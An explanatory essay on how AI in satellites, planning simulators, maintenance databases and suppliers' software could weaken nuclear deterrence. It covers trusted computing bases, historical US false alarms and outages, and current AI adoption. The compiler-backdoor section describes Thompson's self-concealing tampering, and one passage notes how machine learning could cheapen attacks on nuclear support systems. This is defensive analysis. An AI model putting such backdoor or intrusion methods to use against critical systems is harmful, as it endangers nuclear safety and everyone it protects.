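# How AI in the supporting systems of nuclear forces could weaken deterrence

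## Nuclear deterrence, its command systems, and the argument about AI

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that a nuclear response will follow. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) reported that all nine were modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military artificial intelligence (AI).

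Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, described how adding AI to satellites, planning tools, supply software and other systems that nuclear forces rely on could make states less sure that those forces, their own or a rival's, will work as intended. This danger is less direct than the one at the center of most discussion of AI and nuclear weapons, that a machine might one day decide to launch. To follow the argument, a reader needs to know what deterrence requires and how many systems support it.

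### Striking second

A state deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate after suffering one, which strategists call a second-strike capability. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) explained why this capability is hard to achieve, at a time when many people believed that hydrogen bombs on both sides had made general war impossible. One journalist had written that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and missiles and the Americans had only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even with the bombers scattered over ten sites in very strong shelters, he put the chance of one surviving an attack at about one in a million.

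In his account, a retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker can look for weakness in any of these six tasks.

American planners still do sums of this kind. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, gives the formulas:

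PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

DE = PA × PD

PA is the probability that a weapon arrives and detonates in the target area. It is the product of the weapon's reliability in tests (WSR), its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch (PLS) and its chance of penetrating the defences (PTP). The "damage expectancy" (DE) is PA multiplied by PD, the probability that a weapon that arrives causes the intended damage. If WSR, PLS, PTP and PD were each 0.9, DE would be about 0.66.

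The formula has no factor for Wohlstetter's third hurdle, so anyone who uses it assumes that a leader has decided and that the order has reached the crew. A failure at that point can also be much larger than the others, because an order that never goes out can keep the whole force from firing, not just one faulty missile. Elsewhere in the chapter, the Department of Defense acknowledges this dependence, stating as US policy that the deterrent is only as effective as its command network.

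Deterrence also depends on what the enemy believes. A nuclear weapon alone does not make a deterrent, as Lindsay (2019) argued in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*. Rivals must expect punishment if they cross a line. They must also expect to escape it if they do not, because otherwise they gain nothing by holding back.

### From sensor to submarine

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the collection of sensors, communications links, command posts and procedures through which leaders detect an attack, decide what to do, and send orders to nuclear forces. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034. The American system grew piece by piece,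 without an overall design. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces its growth from a line of Arctic radars built in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers, through the missile-warning radars of 1961, to the warning satellites of the 1970s. It divides today's system into sensors, command posts, communications and the forces themselves.

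Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then track the missile in flight. The military wants both kinds of evidence because they rest on different physical principles, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Staff combine the readings with intelligence and confirm them by voice with the sensor sites. For North America, the commander of the joint US-Canadian air defence command judges whether the warning is valid. The assessment then goes to the President in an emergency conference call. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes, so these steps must be finished early enough to leave time for a decision.

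The main command post is in the Pentagon, and another is at the headquarters of US Strategic Command in Nebraska. Aircraft take over if an attack destroys both. One, a modified Boeing 747 called the E-4B, is always ready to take off within minutes. Another, the E-6B, can relay the President's orders to submarines and launch land-based missiles if the control centres on the ground have been destroyed.

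Communications link the other parts of the system through telephone lines, undersea cables, radio relays aboard aircraft, hardened military satellites, and some commercial equipment. The Department of Defense expects part of this network to keep working through nuclear explosions and part of it to drop out for minutes or hours. The network carries orders to the forces, which in the United States are silo-based missiles, submarines, and bombers. Their crews must be able to receive an order and check that it is genuine.

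Much of the work of NC3 is more routine. Its official functions include planning and "force management", which covers the assignment, training, deployment and maintenance of the forces. Lindsay adds the intelligence reports that leaders use to judge what sort of crisis they are in, and the research, testing and procurement that produce the sensors, links and weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) suggests that the boundary of NC3 is even vaguer. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, reports that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that even the fullest official descriptions leave out a "staggering number" of ordinary military networks and sensors that feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. Supporting, or peripheral, systems are those outside the core launch chain but necessary to it, such as relay satellites, planning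 simulators, maintenance databases and suppliers' software.

### Always and never

The people who design and run NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use, and that they can never be used without that authority or set off by accident. Specialists call this the always/never requirement.

Lindsay explains that keeping a nuclear weapon ready to fire at a moment's notice makes it more likely to be used by mistake, but adding safeguards makes it more likely to be destroyed or disabled before anyone can fire it. Moving forces in a crisis involves the same trade-off. Mobile missiles are harder to hit once they leave their bases, but commanders in the field may then need advance permission to fire in case they lose contact with the capital, which makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

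Lindsay uses the film *Dr. Strangelove* as an illustration. The Soviets have built a doomsday machine that responds automatically to any attack, and the Americans have given a deranged officer enough authority to send his bombers. Each side meant to make retaliation certain, but together they cause a war that neither government ordered. Real militaries manage the tension with duplicate links, alternative plans and well-drilled procedures, all of which add more parts that have to work.

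### Two timescales of fear

Strategic stability, in the narrow sense that matters for command systems, is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive either to strike first or to build up their forces. Acton, in *Strategic Stability*, cites Edward Warner, a US arms-control negotiator, who counted three uses of the term, the widest being a world in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations.

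Crisis stability concerns the temptation to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the theory in 1960. If one side's weapons can destroy the other's before launch, firing first may bring a real advantage. A leader who fears that the rival is about to fire therefore has a reason to fire first, and the rival, who can follow the same reasoning, has one too. Schelling argued that mutual fear of surprise attack can start a war when relations are already close to breaking, though not that it does so alone. Acton accordingly calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. He thinks a frightened state is much more likely to use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt an all-out disarming strike.

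Arms-race stability concerns the temptation to build more weapons. Acton attributes this temptation to the same fear operating over a longer period, and he sorts a worried state's possible responses by how long they take. The state can fire within minutes or days. It can raise the alert level of its forces within hours or days, as China did in October 1969, when the defence minister Lin Biao feared a Soviet nuclear attack. It can move existing weapons over months and build new ones over years. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba and approved a large build-up of long-range forces, partly because he had learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous year's Berlin crisis.

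Acton's definitions cover both perceived and actual incentives. A government that believes its forces are vulnerable is under the same pressure whether or not it is right.

### First-order and higher-order effects

Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, means building software by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules. To make a program that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs, developers collect thousands of labelled pictures and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The program may work very well even though nobody wrote down the rules it follows. Avin and Amadae discuss machine learning together with autonomy, a machine's ability to carry out a task without human direction. Programmers can also produce autonomy with hand-written rules.

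Avin was then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Amadae taught politics at the University of Helsinki. Their essay was a chapter in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume Vincent Boulanin edited for SIPRI. They observed that most earlier writing had dealt with first-order effects, which follow when a state puts AI into nuclear command systems or delivery vehicles. One example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself once deployed. Higher-order effects arise from AI in more peripheral systems. Avin and Amadae mention the systems aboard satellites that relay messages and images, the simulators planners use to test strategies, and the networks that bring news to civilian officials.

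Six years later Shanahan made much the same distinction. He considers the automation of launch authority well understood and relatively easy to prohibit, but he calls the indirect entry of AI into systems adjacent to nuclear ones "all but certain". He also warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what their advisers tell them.

Avin and Amadae concede that it is hard to trace a path from one compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch, or to an enemy blocking an authorised one. But even a state that has not found such a path can start to worry that a patient, well-funded adversary has.

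### The argument, premise by premise

Avin and Amadae do not number their claims. The list below is a reconstruction, and its wording and order are not theirs.

1. Nuclear deterrence depends on many supporting systems as well as on the core launch chain.
2. AI inside those systems makes it harder to establish that they are sound.
3. AI in the hands of an attacker makes attacks on those systems cheaper.
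4. Doubt about whether the systems are sound weakens deterrence.
5. Rivals cannot easily remove each other's doubt, which hampers arms control, although the shared danger also gives them a reason to cooperate.

The first premise restates the always/never requirement in computer security terms. Authorised people must always be able to detect a threat and to launch, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch. Engineers call everything that must work correctly for that policy to hold the trusted computing base, and Avin and Amadae think that a nuclear deterrent's trusted computing base includes far more than the launch equipment.

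Premises 2 and 3 are independent. The second concerns weaknesses a state introduces into its own forces, since its engineers cannot examine learned behaviour as fully as they can hand-written rules. The third concerns attacks by others, and would apply even to a state with no AI in its forces. Avin and Amadae start from the view that no computer system is perfectly secure, and that defenders succeed by making attacks too expensive or too risky to be worth trying. Machine learning could make attacks less expensive. An attacker might use it to search procurement records for clues to a rival's equipment, and then to search the equipment's code for flaws. In both cases, Avin and Amadae describe existing threats growing larger, not a new category of threat.

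Premise 4 moves the argument from engineering to strategy. Intruders try to stay hidden, so a government cannot conclude that its systems are sound just because it has found nothing wrong with them. If a rival has secretly impaired its forces, the government may keep making threats it can no longer carry out. If it only suspects this, it may overestimate its own weakness and feel pressed to act early. The second case is the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described, here caused by suspected tampering.

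The pessimistic half of premise 5 comes more from Lindsay than from Avin and Amadae. A state has to show its nuclear forces for them to deter anyone, but it has to hide a cyber intrusion, because a victim who discovers how the intruder got in will close that route. Lindsay therefore sees little hope for cyber arms control. He argues that a promise not to deceive is good cover for deception. Avin and Amadae put more weight on the other half. The United States could lose the most if a bug or an attack caused part of Russia's nuclear command system to malfunction, so it has a selfish interest in Russia's systems being well defended.

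Avin and Amadae conclude with two recommendations, which address premises 2 and 3. The first is that each state keep autonomy and machine learning out of its nuclear command and the intelligence and surveillance systems that serve it, which a state can do alone. The second is coordination, because a state can't decide alone what others will use against those systems. States would refrain from cyber operations against one another's nuclear systems and personnel, and share what they know about defence. Avin and Amadae want this to include rivals as well as allies, arguing that China, Russia and the United States want different things but none of them would benefit from a nuclear conflict.

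## Which computers a nuclear deterrent has to trust

The argument starts from the undisputed general premise that deterrence depends on many supporting systems. Missile forces, for example, need satellites and spare parts. A government that treated every computer it owned as a nuclear computer would protect none of them well, so it has to work out which ones could do real damage. Computer security engineers have made this kind of distinction since the 1970s, and Avin and Amadae borrowed their method.

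### The trusted computing base

Avin and Amadae use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must work if a security policy is to hold. They take the term from criteria that the US Department of Defense issued in 1985 for grading the security of computers. The policy has to come first, because a computer can be secure only against the particular things its owners have decided must never happen. Owners with different worries therefore have different trusted bases.

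The 1985 criteria call for a small trusted base. Ideally, everything outside it could fail, or even be malicious, without violating the security policy, and examiners could concentrate entirely on the base. The criteria also warn about systems whose builders added security afterwards. In those systems, the trusted base spreads over most of the machine, nobody can analyse it as a whole, and examiners have to rely on tests, which never cover every case. American nuclear command was built piecemeal and looks much more like these systems than like the ideal.

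In this vocabulary, a component is "trusted" if its failure would break the policy, and "trustworthy" if people have good reason to rely on it. If a cashier holds the only key to the safe, the bank trusts him even if he is a thief. A nuclear state should worry most about components that are trusted but not known to be trustworthy. It can gather better evidence about such a component or redesign the system so that less depends on it.

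Avin and Amadae's policy for nuclear deterrence has three requirements: detect threats, launch when authorised, and never launch otherwise. The trusted base therefore includes, at a minimum, every command, communications, intelligence or surveillance system whose malfunction or compromise would undermine any of these requirements.

### Would its failure break the policy?

A device that checks the codes on a launch order belongs in the base because rejecting a genuine order would violate clause (b) and accepting a forged one would violate clause (c).

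A relay satellite is harder to classify. If it is the only link to a submarine, losing it breaks clause (b). If an aircraft can also send orders by radio, losing either one alone does not break the clause, so the test puts both outside the trusted base, even though losing both would leave the submarine out of reach. Engineers who study the safety of reactors and airliners avoid this problem by listing "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of parts whose joint failure brings the system down. The code device is a cut set on its own, and the satellite and the aircraft form one together. Clause (c) does not require trusting the satellite if the crew checks the code on receipt, because a hijacked satellite could then block or delay an order but could not forge one.

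A planning simulator is hard to classify, partly because its errors could go unnoticed for years. Suppose officers use it to assign weapons to targets, and it overstates how many weapons would survive an attack. Every order would still go out and every surviving weapon would still fire, so on a strict reading of the three clauses nothing has failed. But the force could be much weaker than the government believed. Wohlstetter's retaliatory force had to reach and destroy its targets as well as receive its orders, and a policy that also covered those tasks would include the simulator in the base.

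A false entry in a maintenance database, showing that technicians have replaced an ageing part, could leave one missile unable to fire. That hardly matters in a force of hundreds, but it would if the same false entry were in every missile's record, unless technicians also open the missiles and look.

Avin and Amadae extend their concern to the networks that carry news to the public and to civilian officials. The test nearly fails here, because recognising a threat that calls for a nuclear response is partly a political judgement. Forged reports of mobilisation could lead a leader to judge badly, but so could a poor briefing or a sleepless night. If the trusted base includes everything that can influence a president, it has no limit, and the concept doesn't help an engineer decide what to protect. It would probably be more workable to leave news out of the base and forbid officers to raise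 an alert on news alone.

### A compiler that hides its own tampering

A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. It runs in a contractor's office, perhaps years before a radar or a missile enters service, and is unlikely to appear on any diagram of a nuclear command system. Ken Thompson gave the classic reason for worrying about it anyway in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

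He began with a harmless example. Programmers wrote the C compiler in C, so an older version has to compile each new one. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to handle a new symbol, "\v", which stands for the vertical tab character. The old compiler rejects the symbol, so the programmer first writes in the character's code number, 11, and compiles. The new binary can translate "\v", so the programmer replaces the number in the source with "\v". Later versions still translate the symbol correctly, because each binary copies the number into the next, even though it no longer appears anywhere in the source.

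Thompson then used the trick to hide a back door in the login program, which checks passwords. He altered the compiler so that whenever it translated that program, it made the program accept a second password, which he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added another that detected when the compiler was translating itself and inserted both changes into the result. After compiling once and installing the binary, he could delete both changes from the source. From then on the login program accepted his password, though neither its source code nor the compiler's showed any trace of the back door.

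Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code will protect a user from untrusted code. He added that he could have tampered with an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead of a compiler, and that the lower the level, the harder the tampering is to find. The Pentagon's 1985 security criteria left the correctness of compilers to future grades, which would be stricter than any that examiners could then award. Attackers have since used tampered programming tools. wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016), a programmer's notes on the lecture, lists cases involving Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015.

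Diverse double-compiling is a partial remedy. An examiner compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output bit by bit with the suspect compiler. If the two match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. The examiner needs the source code and a second compiler without the same tampering, and a military that buys finished equipment may have neither.

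A compiler is as important as the most important software it compiles. If the same compiler built the software for a main system and its backup, tampering with it could disable both.

### Two hundred parts, and some spares

A made-up case gives a sense of how much the size of the trusted base matters. Imagine 200 components, a little fewer than the 250 systems in the estimate for American nuclear command. Assume that the deterrent needs every one of them, that an adversary has compromised each with the same probability *p*, and that the cases are independent. The chance that all 200 are sound is

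(1 − *p*)^200

The chance that all 200 are sound is about 82% if *p* is 0.1%, and about 13% if *p* is 1%. To be 99% sure of that, a government would need *p* to be about one in 20,000. It is hard to imagine an inspection that could establish such a low figure for an attack designed to stay hidden.

Both assumptions are too pessimistic, though. Compromises tend to cluster, since one supplier or one stolen password may open many systems, and clustering raises the chance that nothing is wrong. In the extreme case, where the 200 components are either all compromised or all sound, a *p* of 1% leaves a 99% chance that everything is sound. Militaries also keep spares and try to avoid building long chains in which every link is necessary.

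Suppose an order can travel by three independent channels, each with a 1% chance of failing. All three fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that the three channels share one component, say a clock or a piece of encryption software, which fails with probability 0.1%. The chance of total failure becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

which is about a thousand times higher. A fourth channel would barely change it, and neither would making each channel ten times more reliable. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail from one shared cause. The clustering that made the chain of 200 look better is what ruins the spares. And while a worn-out chip fails at random, an attacker goes looking for the shared component.

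Spares also help with only the "always" half of the always/never requirement. If three channels can each carry a launch order, a forged order can be inserted into any of them. For warning of an attack, designers can instead require two sensors to agree. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm 1% of the time, both do so only 0.01% of the time. But a real attack then goes unconfirmed if either sensor misses it, so if each has a 1% chance of missing it, the chance that it goes unconfirmed is nearly 2%.

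### False attacks in 1979 and 1980

American missile warning relied on this kind of agreement between infrared satellites and ground radars. The satellites had to be sensitive, and they picked up a great deal. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), officers held 3,703 routine conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980 about readings or sensor changes that turned out to be neither threatening nor ambiguous. They held another 147 about possible threats to North America.

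The cross-check covered the sensors, but the two famous failures of those years happened in the computers and communication lines that carried the sensors' data to people.

Those computers belonged to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Warnings went from there to the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, to the Pentagon, and to the Pentagon's alternate command centre in Maryland. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in the NORAD system in its 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System*. Its auditors judged the communications segment to be the "single most critical element".

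On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Staff at the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which reported no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

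According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test on NORAD's computers and somehow reached the live warning display. The declassified record leaves the cause unclear, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. The usual account, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, comes from newspaper reports that followed Pentagon briefings, and the paper treats it as a distortion. Before the incident, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force built a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO.

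In March 1980 the commander assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent this from happening again. Less than three months later, for a different reason, the screens again showed large numbers of missiles.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which reported no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down and stayed aboard. Then SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A Pentagon screen showed 200 missiles from submarines, and after that 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted just over half an hour. Three days later, NORAD was running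 its computers in the same configuration to find the fault when the false missiles reappeared, and SAC sent its crews out again.

Investigators traced the trouble to a chip costing less than fifty cents. As Hart and Goldwater explained, it sat in a communications multiplexer, a device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into message form. The multiplexer also constantly sent filler messages so that the other command posts could see that their lines were working. The filler had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Nobody at NORAD could see this because NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages.

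Even this explanation has gaps. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) also points out that stray twos do not explain every false reading, since one screen briefly showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May and another showed six on 6 June.

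A line check is a very peripheral function, and its designers had meant it to make the network more dependable. NORAD's main remedy was to change the filler to an ordinary test message with no field for missiles, so that a fault in the filler could no longer look like an attack. This followed the logic of the trusted computing base, though those involved may not have used that term. NORAD also gave its staff a display of outgoing messages.

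### Fifty missiles out of contact

The false alarms threatened clause (a) of the policy, the detection of real threats. The incident at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming concerned clause (b), the ability to launch. On 23 October 2010, launch crews there lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports that these made up one-ninth of the American land-based missile force.

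The squadron had five launch control centres, which protected it against the loss of one or two, but they shared a communications network. Each centre regularly sends status queries to the missiles. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these queries had fallen out of step and jammed the system, as if 50 people were talking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency. All five centres lost contact together, a clear case of common-mode failure that, as in 1980, spread through a routine health check.

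Officials suspected a circuit board, and experts found that the same type of part had failed at two other missile sites, according to Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010). The spokesman told the Associated Press, in *Air Force teams working to isolate missile glitch*, that the fault might lie in the part or in how it was installed. The Air Force found no evidence of sabotage and said it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles, presumably because aircraft such as the E-6B can send launch commands by radio. If so, the backup worked because it did not run through the cables that the five centres shared.

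### The operators caught it

An obvious reply to all three stories is that people noticed the errors and corrected them, and nothing terrible happened. Hart and Goldwater took this view of June 1980, writing that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war and that "the total system worked properly" because its human part corrected its electronic part. Brown likewise told Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of any irretrievable action. GAO, however, wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis.

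The reply counts against the broadest version of the first premise. Read literally, the membership test excludes the multiplexer chip from the trusted base, because the chip failed and the policy held. Anyone who claims that a fault in any supporting system could make deterrence fail has to explain why these faults did not. But the chip's failure did remove one layer, and safety then depended on the rest of the cut set, which was the sensors, their direct lines to the command posts, and the officers on duty.

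Hart and Goldwater reported that the officers had three clues that the alarm was false: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different things. The last two clues existed only because the fault was random. An adversary who planted false data would presumably make it plausible and send the same picture to everyone. The 1979 alarm came close to that, since software built to imitate an attack produced output that appeared at several command posts at once. That left the check with the radar sites. The officers could overrule one machine because they had another, independent machine to consult, so it is misleading to count human judgement as a safeguard separate from the computers.

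The officers were also slow to rely on their sensors. As *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* stresses, the sensors reported no attack from the start, yet the officers kept giving weight to a display of random numbers. On 3 June they called a higher-level conference after every command post had concluded that the data were false. On 6 June SAC sounded the alarm again, although everyone knew the system was producing errors, and took 13 minutes to stand down after the others had finished. The article adds that calling NORAD might not resolve the doubt if the screen showed an AI program's assessment and NORAD's own staff did not know how the program had reached it.

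Lucky timing also helped. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have gone further if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm, or if relations had been worse that week. He also thought that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let the Pentagon avoid asking why it had designed a system in which such small things mattered. In 1985, after the repairs of 1980 and 1981, GAO told Congress that NORAD's false events "have not stopped".

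Despite their confidence, Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first, a danger opposite to accidental war. They had noticed "an air of confusion" once the officers decided that the data were wrong. By the evening of 6 June 1980, SAC's display had shown false missiles on three days out of ten. An officer who saw 200 more the next morning would have had good reason to assume that the display was wrong again.

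## Where AI and outside suppliers are entering nuclear systems

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from computers running software that people had written line by line. Much of the American command system still dates from that era. General Davis, who heads the Air Force command in charge of bombers and land-based missiles, told the Senate in April 2026 that nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) rests on Cold War-era architecture (*FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) reports that thirty specialists who met in Washington in February 2025 thought much of the system was too old to run modern AI at all. AI has spread faster in the systems around the launch chain.

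Two assessments from 2026 seem to disagree about how fast AI is entering nuclear systems. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office tasks. In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, argued in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, and listed intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support.

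The two lists overlap considerably, which is probably why both assessments can be right. Scharre and Depp described what the Pentagon wants AI for, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative described where it ends up. A program bought to analyse intelligence about Iran becomes part of the nuclear enterprise when the same analysts use it to write about a nuclear rival's missiles, even if nobody decided to build AI for nuclear forces.

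The table shows what was publicly known about the United States at the end of 2026. "Deployed" means that officials or well-placed specialists have described a use as current. "Tested" means that somebody has run a trial. "Planned" means that the government has asked for the work or a company has begun developing it. "Inferred" means that the entry is a conclusion outsiders have drawn from related facts.

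| Function | Use of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sensors | Hand-written rules that combine sensor data | Deployed |
| Warning sensors | Machine learning to remove false missile tracks | Planned |
| Cyber defence of NC3 | Machine learning to detect intrusions | Deployed, extent unknown |
| Intelligence analysis | Tools already in use in conventional war | Inferred for nuclear work |
| Planning and decision support | Tools already in use in conventional war | Inferred for nuclear work |
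| Missile maintenance | An AI agent to search and combine records | Planned |
| Warhead stewardship | Commercial reasoning model on a classified supercomputer | Deployed |
| Warhead stewardship | AI-assisted design of a flight test vehicle | Tested |
| Business software | AI for back-office work across the Pentagon | Inferred for nuclear offices |

### Early warning and network defence

Participants in the 2025 workshop reported that the US warning system uses "classic AI", an older kind of program that follows hand-written rules, to combine data from several command centres. They counted this as AI because they defined the term broadly, to include any computer doing a task that used to need human intelligence. Engineers can read hand-written rules, so Avin and Amadae's worry about learned behaviour that nobody can fully examine hardly applies to them. The participants thought the military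 was probably also exploring machine learning, but they could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, which produces text and images.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile, which reduces the number of false tracks operators have to deal with. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" to combine scattered sensor data quickly enough for commanders to act on. The office complained that existing tools are poor at distinguishing closely spaced objects, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*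 (Peck, 2026). Peck presents the project as missile defence. A role in nuclear warning is a reasonable inference, because some of the same radars and satellites serve both purposes.

Agahi also hopes that AI could recognise a faulty sensor from odd patterns in its readings, and points out that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Such monitoring would not have prevented the false alarm of June 1980, when the sensors were working properly and showed no attack. The faulty chip was in the device that wrote NORAD's messages.

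The use of AI in network defence is further along. Davis told the Senate that the command was using "advanced analytics and machine learning" to detect and resist intrusions and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic until it stops working. Scharre and Depp also say that work on NC3 cybersecurity has continued. Neither account identifies a product or gives the number of networks covered.

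Whether such a tool belongs in the trusted computing base depends on what it can do. If it only raises an alarm, its failure leaves the network about as exposed as before, but with more complacent staff. If it can also block traffic on its own, it could misclassify a genuine order as an attack and block it, which would violate the requirement that authorised launches go through. A defensive program also needs a wide view of the network it defends, so an intruder who takes it over gets the same view.

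### Intelligence and planning

Agahi recounts that the American military used AI during the 2026 war against Iran to analyse intelligence and pick out possible targets much faster than before. The evidence that nuclear planners use similar tools is indirect.

AI is entering nuclear systems partly through Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services. AI is central to the plan's "make sense" stage, in which software sorts incoming information for a commander. The fourth of the plan's five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). When nuclear and conventional operations use the same systems, which strategists call entanglement, a decision to put AI into conventional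 command is also partly a decision about nuclear command.

In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said the command was exploring every possible technology for modernising NC3, and that AI could improve decisions and help combine nuclear with conventional operations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* quotes him and adds that he also called for research into the cascading risks AI might introduce. Outsiders can learn little from his remarks about what his staff were using at the time, because he was describing intentions.

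The most far-reaching claim is in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, where the journalist Daniel Boguslaw argues from government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements that AI is entering "left-of-launch" work, which means bombing a missile's launcher or sabotaging its systems before it can be fired. He thinks the military is adding AI both to the systems that predict a launch and to the means of preventing one. This is still an inference, but if he is right, this use of AI should alarm Russia and China more than any other.

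One new planning program, the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, is certain. Davis described it as an upgrade that merges older mission-planning systems into a single tool that staff can use together in real time. He mentioned no AI in it, but the merger still matters because one failure could now disrupt all the planning that used to be spread across separate systems.

The workshop participants considered AI riskier in planning, targeting and decision support than in maintenance. They wanted any planning tool to rest on "ground truth rather than theory", but very little ground truth exists for nuclear war. Some liked the idea of using AI to give a president more minutes to decide. Others expected faster analysis to speed up the crisis itself and use up the time saved.

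### Sixty sets of records for one missile

The Air Force has to keep 400 Minuteman III missiles ready to fire, and the missile has been on alert for 55 years. Davis reported that 98% were fit for their mission. He also counted 410 "age-out risks", parts of the weapon system whose ageing could take missiles out of service. He said suppliers were closing and replacement parts were becoming hard to find.

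In July 2026 the Air Force asked industry for an AI agent to help maintain its Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles. The data needed for this work are spread across about 60 disconnected systems, including local hard drives, and staff spend many hours compiling them by hand to work out, for example, when a part will need replacing. The agent would gather design drawings, maintenance data and other records into one interface and keep it nearly up to date. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026), the Air Force admitted that earlier attempts to centralise the data had failed. The first phase would cover sensitive but unclassified information, and secret material might follow. The request described no role for AI in launching or operating the missiles.

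Most specialists see little danger in using AI for maintenance, and the workshop participants agreed that it could even make the weapons safer. They are surely right that a single mistake about one missile would pose little danger, since the rest of the force would still work.

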